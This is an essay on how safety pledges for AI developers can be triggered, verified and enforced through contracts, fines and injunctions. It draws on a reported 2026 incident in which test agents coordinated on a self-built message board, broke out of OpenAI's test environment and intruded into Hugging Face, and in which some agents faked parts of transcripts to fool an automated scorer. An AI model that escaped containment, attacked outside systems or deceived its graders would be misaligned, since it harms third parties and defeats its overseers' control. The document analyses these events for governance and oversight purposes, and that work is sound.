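OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tasks in an environment it believed was isolated, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

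Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated afterwards. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they had built. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

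| Date, 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI, and used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
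| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet by a new route and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access and copied private code and data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
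| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests on 19 July; it found the link to Hugging Face the next day and informed the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face and OpenAI date the start of the intrusion differently. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face dates it from an action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July to one at 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, when agents first made a Hugging Face server reveal its internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, dated the detection to "earlier this week". At that point Hugging Face had reported the intrusion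 to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it.

OpenAI's response in July failed mainly at detection. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server three days and 16 hours later. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents got out. Almost all of that delay came before the alert. Responders acted within six hours of it, so a faster decision on 19 July would have made no difference to Hugging Face. In June the failure was in the decision instead. The alert came within a day of the agents' taking over Artifactory, but the staff on call let the run continue. Stopping that run alone might not have prevented the later attack, which came from new runs and used a different flaw. Halting all such tests until OpenAI understood the message board probably would have prevented it.

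OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that monitoring software reads the models' written reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff paged about a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time to stop the agents. But the pause still depends on a person, and OpenAI can change the procedure at any time. It is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, which would make the stop self-executing.

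A pledge limited to public release would not have applied to this incident. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and the company did not intend to release it. (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that OpenAI had called it a "pre-release model" in July, which suggested a planned launch.) A promise not to release it without safeguards would therefore never have taken effect. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, with filters that OpenAI says would have flagged the ExploitGym work as high-risk. OpenAI could have kept a promise to release Sol only with those filters and still run an unfiltered copy in the test.

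Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asking for visibility into both testing before release and how companies use their own AI internally. A pledge can go beyond visibility and forbid the developer to run the model anywhere, for any purpose, unless the containment meets a stated standard. Tests would need containment strong enough for what they test, but no exemption from the rule.

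### Writing the trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional pledges, or if-then commitments, in 2023, described their basic design in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Each commitment names a dangerous ability, the "tripwire", and the safeguards that a developer must have in place once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release, and if necessary development, until they are. In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker in this example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

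Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this ability, because the volunteers would have to make the weapon. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or a human expert can play the part of the model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. The most common method is to give the model questions that are easier than the real task. If the model does badly on them, it probably can't do the real task either, but the developer learns much less if it does well.

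**A measured capability threshold** starts the restriction when a model reaches a set score on a named test. The developer can dispute a high score by arguing that the model had memorised similar questions, and critics can dispute a low one by arguing that better prompts, extra training or more tools might have raised it. The model may also have interfered with the record. Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked small parts to try to fool the scorer. The restriction can also start too late if the developer tests only before release, after months of internal use, or if later improvements take a finished model past the threshold. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by setting the trigger at a score that shows the danger is near. The pledge should also fix the test version, the effort the testers must make, and how often they repeat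 the test during training.

**A "cannot rule out" standard** starts the restriction when the developer can't show that the model lacks the ability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The standard takes effect earlier than a threshold, since nobody has to prove the danger. But Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire ability completely, so the standard, read literally, would restrict every model forever. Developers will read it less literally, and the dispute will then be about how much doubt is enough. A drafter can narrow that dispute by listing the results that count as ruling the ability out. The restriction will still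 start too late if nobody has to run the tests by a particular date.

**A missing safeguard** is easier to check than an ability, because it concerns the developer's precautions. For example, the restriction might apply whenever the developer has no tested means of halting every copy of a model within an hour. A safeguard that exists but doesn't work is a harder case. OpenAI's test environment had isolation controls, and a checklist could have recorded them as present on 7 July, but the agents got out the next day through a flaw nobody had known about. If the trigger is a failed safeguard, people may not learn of the failure until it has caused harm. It is better to count a safeguard as missing until a skilled team has tried and failed to defeat it, and to make the developer repeat the test for each more capable model.

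**A missed audit** is the simplest trigger to judge. If a report is due on 1 March and the verifier has not delivered it, the restriction starts on 2 March. People can still argue about whether a thin report counts as an audit, so the pledge has to state the minimum scope. It also has to put the risk of delay on the developer, because a developer that withheld documents will blame the auditor for the delay. The weakness of this trigger is that, with an audit every six months, a model that becomes dangerous the day after one may run for half a year before the next.

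**A fixed quantity of computing power** has the advantage that the developer can predict when a training run will reach it. A run's total operations are roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed used, and the duration. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of full speed. It performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and passes a limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days, so a verifier has months of warning.

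The disputes are about what to count, such as failed runs, later rounds of training, or the work of an older model whose output trains the new one. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI described the prototype in the July attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the prototype, unlike Sol, had been trained to persist and to work with other agents, which a count of operations would not reveal. And as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a fixed limit takes effect later and later relative to the danger.

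None of these triggers is good enough alone, but a drafter can make one set a deadline for another. Passing a set amount of computing power could oblige the developer to have the model tested within 30 days, and an overdue or inconclusive test could start the restriction. The developer then gains nothing by delaying the test. If the testers are allowed to report anything alarming, this arrangement also gives some protection against dangers that nobody listed, as was probably the case with agents organising themselves through a package store.

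An exception for careless rivals should be drafted as carefully as the main trigger. Karnofsky suggested that early pledges could lapse if a developer outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model. A developer will often lack the information to judge this alone, as Anthropic admits of its own clause. The pledge should therefore specify what evidence is enough, and the main trigger's verifier should assess it.

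### Choosing the verifier

The developer is the fastest verifier because it already has the logs and controls the machines. For internal use, where *H* may be only hours, nobody else is likely to be quick enough. But the developer also wants to get its results and launch on time. OpenAI's account of the June alert gives no sign of bad faith, and the company accepts that, in hindsight, early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Still, the people who judged the alert worked for the company whose test they would have interrupted. A pledge can require the developer's staff to pause when in doubt and allow only an outsider to end the pause. Mistaken pauses would then delay the developer's work, so the outsider has to be available at short notice.

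A paid auditor, of the kind companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord, can check safeguards and records thoroughly over several weeks. The company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. A fixed term and a fee paid in advance would reduce that pressure. The contract also determines who sees the result. OpenAI has publicly described the confidentiality and publication terms that govern its work with outside testers, and a verifier bound by such terms needs an express right to announce that the trigger has been met.

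An independent evaluator that takes no money from the developer has less reason to please it, but still depends on it for access. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the independent audit, and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

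The investigation produced detailed findings that OpenAI had not published in July, and its report calls it an excellent precedent. But the report appeared more than six weeks after the breach, too late to trigger a stop. An independent evaluator can serve as verifier only if it already has access when the trigger condition is met, so the pledge must grant that access in advance.

In August 2026, the White House presented leading AI companies with a voluntary framework for government testing of AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a developer can give testers a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Under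 a June presidential order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. The administration does not plan to publish the framework.

The 30 days would give a verifier useful time to judge a model before a hosted release. Models released as open weights appear to fall outside the framework, although checking them before release matters most. The government also wants to review models when they are as close to launch-ready as possible, so the developer may already have used one internally for months. Internal use would be restricted briefly during the review, because the company's employees would have limited access to the model, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites.

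A pledge can't sensibly adopt the government's threshold as its trigger, because outsiders don't know what the threshold is. It could instead forbid release until the developer has submitted the model and received a written result, and require the developer to disclose that it has received one. The government's testers also have to meet the timing condition in their own work. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models it was testing. The actions targeted real people and organisations, using methods including fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and is now building real-time monitoring.

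Employees may notice trouble before any outsider can. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand its significance. A direct line from that team to an outside verifier could have shortened *D* by weeks. But staff may hesitate to use such a line if they can be fired for talking to outsiders, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised that fear.

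The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were allegedly fired for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information in a published letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

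In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to the letter.

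OpenAI's statement did not specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell from it which account is right. If OpenAI is right, ordinary confidentiality rules can stop staff from giving a verifier the facts it needs. If the researchers are right, a developer can invite a verifier in and then punish an employee for talking to it. Either way, a pledge that relies on employees should name the people they may contact at the verifier and list what they may hand over, such as test results, alerts and records of decisions not to stop a run. The developer should write the same permission into its confidentiality policy and employment contracts, because an employee deciding whether to speak will look there first.

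## Money after a breach: damages, agreed sums and fines

A verifier's finding that a developer has broken its pledge has no legal effect unless someone has a right to act on it. Under a promissory restraint, that person can usually get only money. Most safety pledges don't name anyone who holds this right and bring the developer nothing in exchange, so a drafter who wants damages to be available has to name a holder and provide the developer with something in return.

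### Making the pledge a contract

The promisee of a safety pledge, meaning the party that receives the promise, could be a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, a large customer, an investor or a university. The promisee must give something in return, called consideration. Courts seldom ask how much it is worth, so a 1 percent discount on computing power would be enough if the developer made the pledge to get it. Money that an investor paid in a year before the pledge would not be enough, because the developer already had it.

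Two developers can also exchange pledges, each promising to hold back if the other does. This would deal with the competition problem better than a pledge made alone. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to release products could be challenged as one.

If nothing was exchanged for the pledge, a claimant who relied on it can instead use promissory estoppel. The claimant has to show a definite promise, reliance that the promisor should have expected, and an injustice that only enforcement would avoid. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a man gave his granddaughter a note for $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she gave up her job as a bookkeeper. The Nebraska Supreme Court made his estate pay.

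Courts are less willing to enforce companies' public statements. General Motors obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan while telling officials that its investment would keep jobs at the Willow Run plant, and later decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge enforced GM's statements as a promise in 1993. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the decision within months because it regarded the statements as the usual optimism of a company asking for tax relief, not a promise to stay.

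A resident who only takes comfort from a developer's pledge has a weaker claim than the township, which had given up some tax. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge has a more plausible claim. Even if that claim succeeds, a court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which might be the lost pay.

People outside a contract can sue on it only if the parties meant to give them that right. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply water to its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough water, and New York's highest court refused to let the owner sue on the city's contract. Residents benefited from the contract, but the company had not agreed to compensate each of them for a fire. A member of the public who sued on the White House Accord would probably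 lose for the same reason, even if the accord were a contract.

In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued firms that had promised the federal government to create jobs for them and had not done so. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the contracts already fixed what the firms would owe the government, which suggested that they had not agreed to pay everyone else as well. A pledge with an agreed sum should therefore specify who else, if anyone, may sue. Few developers will accept a clause that lets anyone harmed by the model sue, so it is more realistic to name one organisation with the money and staff to bring a case.

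### Why ordinary damages are small

Contract damages are meant to put the promisee where it would have been if the promisor had kept the promise. Suppose a cloud company gives a developer a $1 million discount in exchange for a promise not to publish a model's weights. The developer publishes them, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a group of hospitals, costing them $200 million. The cloud company has lost very little, so it might recover only the discount or a token sum. The hospitals have no contract with either company.

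In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar difficulty by ordering Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to hand over his profits from a book about the fall of Saigon. Snepp had promised to submit his writing about the agency for review before publication, but published the book without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, so it could hardly prove a financial loss.

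A promise not to publish before an outside review closely resembles a safety pledge, and taking the profits from a breach removes the reason for committing one. But the Court relied on Snepp's position of trust as an officer with access to secrets, and a developer does not ordinarily owe its cloud company that kind of loyalty. Courts rarely award profits for an ordinary breach of contract.

### How large a sum would deter

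A developer that cares only about money will keep its pledge if

*q* × *r* × *F* > *G*

Here *G*, the gain from the breach, is what the developer earns by breaching minus what it would have earned by keeping its word. *F* is the sum it would have to pay. The chance that somebody detects the breach is *q*, and the chance that a claimant then wins and collects is *r*.

Suppose a developer can gain $500 million by releasing a model three months before its pledge allows. It estimates a 60 percent chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50 percent chance of having to pay. To deter the early release, the sum owed for the breach has to exceed $1.67 billion, because the developer expects to pay it only 30 percent of the time. If payment would come seven years later and the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the sum has to exceed about $3.2 billion.

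Each term raises a problem for a safety pledge. Outsiders can see a weights release at once, so *q* is close to 1 for that breach, but they may never learn of a forbidden training run or forbidden internal use. Vague wording lowers *r*. *G* can include much more than three months of sales if the developer thinks an early release will win it a lasting lead.

A developer also can't pay more than it has. In the example, if a claimant could collect at most $1.5 billion, the expected payment would never exceed $450 million, and no sum written into the pledge would deter the breach. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make the same point about accidents. Once the harm exceeds a company's resources, damages give it no reason to take further care. The leading developers are now worth far more than they were in 2024, but most of that value is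 in their shares, which would probably fall after a disaster, when claimants would need the money. A drafter should also check which company signs, because a subsidiary with few assets couldn't pay a large sum.

Insurance can weaken deterrence. If the agreed sum is $2 billion, the developer in the example expects a breach to cost it $600 million, so it keeps its pledge. If an insurer covers the first $1 billion, the expected cost falls to $300 million and the breach becomes worthwhile again, unless the insurer has charged enough for the risk or insisted on precautions. California law bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, so insurance should weaken deterrence of careless breaches more than of deliberate ones. Insurance also adds little to what victims can collect. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging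 AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

### Agreed sums and the rule against penalties

Ordinary damages will rarely reach such figures, so the obvious solution is to write the sum into the contract. With liquidated damages, the promisee does not have to prove its loss, which is especially useful when the loss is real but hard to measure.

American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in view of the loss that the parties expected or that actually occurred. If the sum is far too large, courts treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, leaving the promisee to prove ordinary damages. The standard example of a penalty is a sum whose main purpose is to frighten the promisor into performing. In contracts between businesses, California requires the party challenging the clause to prove that it was unreasonable when the parties made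 the contract.

This rule conflicts with the deterrence condition. A deterrent sum depends on what the developer gains and how likely it is to escape payment, but courts compare the sum with what the promisee loses. The cloud company that gave a $1 million discount would have great difficulty defending a clause for $1.67 billion. The developer that signed the pledge, perhaps with some publicity, would be the one asking the court to strike out the clause.

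A drafter can narrow the gap by choosing a promisee that would lose money from a breach. A group of hospitals, banks and software platforms such as Hugging Face could estimate what an attack by an unsafe model would cost its members, and the parties could record the estimate in the contract. The sum would still have to track the members' losses rather than the public's, but the members' losses can be large.

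English law is more accommodating. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed by almost an hour in a free car park, and the operator demanded £85. The operator had lost nothing, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other drivers and £85 was not out of all proportion to it. A charity set up to prevent AI disasters could argue that it has a legitimate interest in a safety pledge being kept, even if a breach costs it nothing. The parties could choose English law for their contract, though nobody knows whether a California court would then enforce a ten-figure sum against a local developer.

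The parties could also describe the payment as a price, so that the developer may release the model early if it pays $1 billion. Courts look at the substance of such terms, but the rule against penalties does not apply to a genuine choice between two ways of performing, because neither is a breach. The drawback is that the developer can then pay to release the model early without breaking its word, which is a clear example of what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule.

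### What a published pledge can prove

A pledge that is not a contract can still be evidence. Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not they have promised anything. The hospitals in the example could therefore sue the developer directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. In one of their illustrations, from 2024, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world.

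A company's own rules carry less weight than the industry's. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman was injured when another operagoer fell on her in the dark, and she pointed out that the opera house had not followed its own procedures for ushers. New York's highest court rejected her claim, because breaking an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care does not prove negligence. The judges sensibly worried that companies would otherwise write laxer rules. But under this ruling, a modest pledge shared by sixteen developers may be more useful to an injured person than a strict one adopted by a single developer.

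The claimant must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which may be hard when a criminal used the model and the victim doesn't know which model it was. Courts might instead classify some AI development as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town, and make the developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts seldom add activities to that category. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

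Deception law instead treats the pledge as a statement that people may have believed. A developer that breaks a promise has not necessarily lied, since it may have meant to keep it at the time. A claim about current practice, such as "we test every model in isolation", is easier to prove false. State attorneys general can sue over misleading statements to the public without showing that anyone had a contract. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive trade practices and negligence among other claims. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Naming Altman personally matters for deterrence, because a sum that is trivial for the company may be significant for the person who makes the decision.

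Investors can also sue under federal securities law, which forbids a company to knowingly or recklessly mislead them about important facts when they buy or sell its shares. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general phrases such as "committed to safety", so a precise pledge exposes a developer to more risk than a vague one. The money goes to shareholders rather than to the people the pledge was supposed to protect.

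### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have gone further and given developers' frameworks a legal effect of their own. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

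Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to publish a required document, or fails to report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

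SB 53 solves the problem of the missing promisee, since the state needs no contract. But a developer may still rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules under the law, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it" (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

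Johnston's group, the Midas Project, alleges that OpenAI has not followed its own framework. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53, and committed in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. In February, Fortune (2026) had reported a similar accusation, which OpenAI also denied, over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that Altman placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under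 the act.

The missing tiers are a fairly clear test of the wording, because anyone can check whether a document contains a number. If a court accepted OpenAI's explanation, a developer could satisfy one framework by citing another, and the statute would add very little to the pledge.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely and repeats that law's statement of purpose almost word for word. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement team on 17 November and was still hiring for it. A separate office in the state's financial regulator runs registration and receives incident reports.

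| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models, internal use and incidents | Register; pay towards the cost of oversight; report on internal use and incidents; make no false statements about compliance with the framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
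| Who may enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general; the regulator's office for some disclosure and payment violations |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's shorter deadline helps only if the incident counts. California's definition covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

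These maximums are small relative to the companies' revenue. The smallest developer that SB 53 classes as large takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, a rate at which OpenAI takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. In the earlier example, with a 30 percent chance of paying, a $1 million fine costs the developer an expected $300,000 against a gain of $500 million. Several violations would raise the total, but the breach would stay profitable unless there were more than 1,600 of them.

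Both acts rely on fines, and neither provides for a court to halt a release because a model is dangerous. New York comes closest. Under the New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of costs. This requirement resembles a licence whose only conditions are paperwork and payment, so the developer of a dangerous model can meet it. The stronger version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, let the attorney general seek an injunction, and set the maximum fine for a first violation at $10 million. The legislature replaced that version before it took effect.

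A state can still ask a court to stop unlawful business conduct under its general statutes, and California has chosen that route against OpenAI.

### The claims over the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face asked for compensation within days of learning who was responsible, but it did not sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the full record of the agents' actions and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, not cash, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either by the end of July, and no agreement seems to have followed.

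Delangue's figure is a negotiating position rather than an estimate of loss. The agents accessed five customer datasets. A court would probably award Hugging Face the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems, which is unlikely to approach $100 million. But Hugging Face has a real loss and an identifiable wrongdoer, which most people who might complain of a broken pledge lack, and it can sue without relying on a pledge.

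The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an order against further unauthorised access but is not seeking damages. It sued in its own name, not for a class of victims, and argues that it can do so because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

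California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit that treats OpenAI's safety assurances as deception. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its published technical and independent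 reports and its strengthened safeguards.

Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its title page does not mention SB 53. Besides court orders, the state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counts each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty for both defendants together is $400,000, but if it counts one for each of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance, the maximum is $5 billion.

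California courts sometimes count in the second way. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the state counted communications such as brochures, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per communication. A general law against deception could therefore cost a developer far more than the statute written for frontier AI. But the case against OpenAI is only weeks old, and the state has to prove that the company's assurances were misleading when it made them.

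### Whether the prospect of paying is enough

The record of money remedies looks poor so far, but court records rarely show the harm a remedy prevented. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to prevent them, including ones that the drafters of a pledge didn't foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of long litigation can itself shape a company's conduct. Insurers can refuse to cover a developer that won't accept inspections, and investors can demand a lower share price from one that takes careless risks. None of these parties has to predict the right trigger or stop a training run at the right moment.

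A copyright case gives this argument some support. In 2025, only about a year after being sued, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose works it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also had to destroy its pirated copies, but it kept its models. Federal law allowed up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, with no need to prove a loss, and the victims could sue together. With roughly 500,000 works at issue, Anthropic could not safely risk a trial. A legislature could create similar claims for broken safety pledges, for instance by fixing a sum per day of forbidden use or per download of forbidden weights.

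Other evidence is less encouraging. Facebook settled a federal case over broken privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating the settlement. Its shares rose the day news of the fine emerged, presumably because investors had expected worse. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect the risks they excluded.

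OpenAI's missing risk tiers are also hard to reconcile with the idea that expected fines guide conduct. Assigning twelve numbers to three releases would have taken almost no effort, so even a small chance of a $1 million fine should have been enough reason to do it. Either OpenAI believed that its other framework was sufficient, or nobody there paid much attention to the penalty.

Money remedies probably work best for harms that are frequent enough to insure and small enough to pay for, such as intrusions into other companies' systems. They work worst for a developer close to bankruptcy. If a forbidden release might save the company, its shareholders keep the gain if the release succeeds and lose only shares that were about to become worthless if it fails.

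## Orders to stop: injunctions and regulators' powers

A developer close to bankruptcy may have little to lose from a claim for damages, but its managers still have to obey a court order or risk jail. A claimant can ask for such an order, called an injunction, before the forbidden act happens.

A court can therefore enforce a promissory restraint by forbidding the act as well as by awarding damages for it. In *Walgreen v. Sara Creek* (1992), the owner of a Milwaukee shopping mall had promised Walgreen, a pharmacy chain, not to let space to a competitor, then planned to bring in a discount store that sold medicines. The owner argued that Walgreen could claim damages instead of an injunction. A federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding the new lease, because Walgreen's lease had about ten years to run and nobody could reliably estimate its lost sales over that time. The injunction gave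 Walgreen a veto over the new lease, which is the kind of protection Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule.

### Four kinds of order

A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are for a few days, until a judge can hear both sides properly. A preliminary injunction lasts until the case ends, and a permanent injunction is part of the final judgment. Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract. If the contract is a promise not to do something, specific performance and a permanent injunction have much the same effect.

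| Order | What the claimant must show | Usual time to a ruling | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Much the same as for a preliminary injunction, plus harm that cannot wait for a full hearing | Hours to a few days | In federal court, 14 days if issued without notice, with one extension; in California, normally until a hearing within 15 or 22 days |
| Preliminary injunction | In federal court: likely success at trial, likely irreparable harm, a favourable balance of hardships, and the public interest | A few weeks to several months | Until judgment |
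| Permanent injunction | Success at trial, irreparable harm, inadequate damages, balance of hardships, and the public interest | One to three years, or a few months if the court hurries | As long as the judgment provides |
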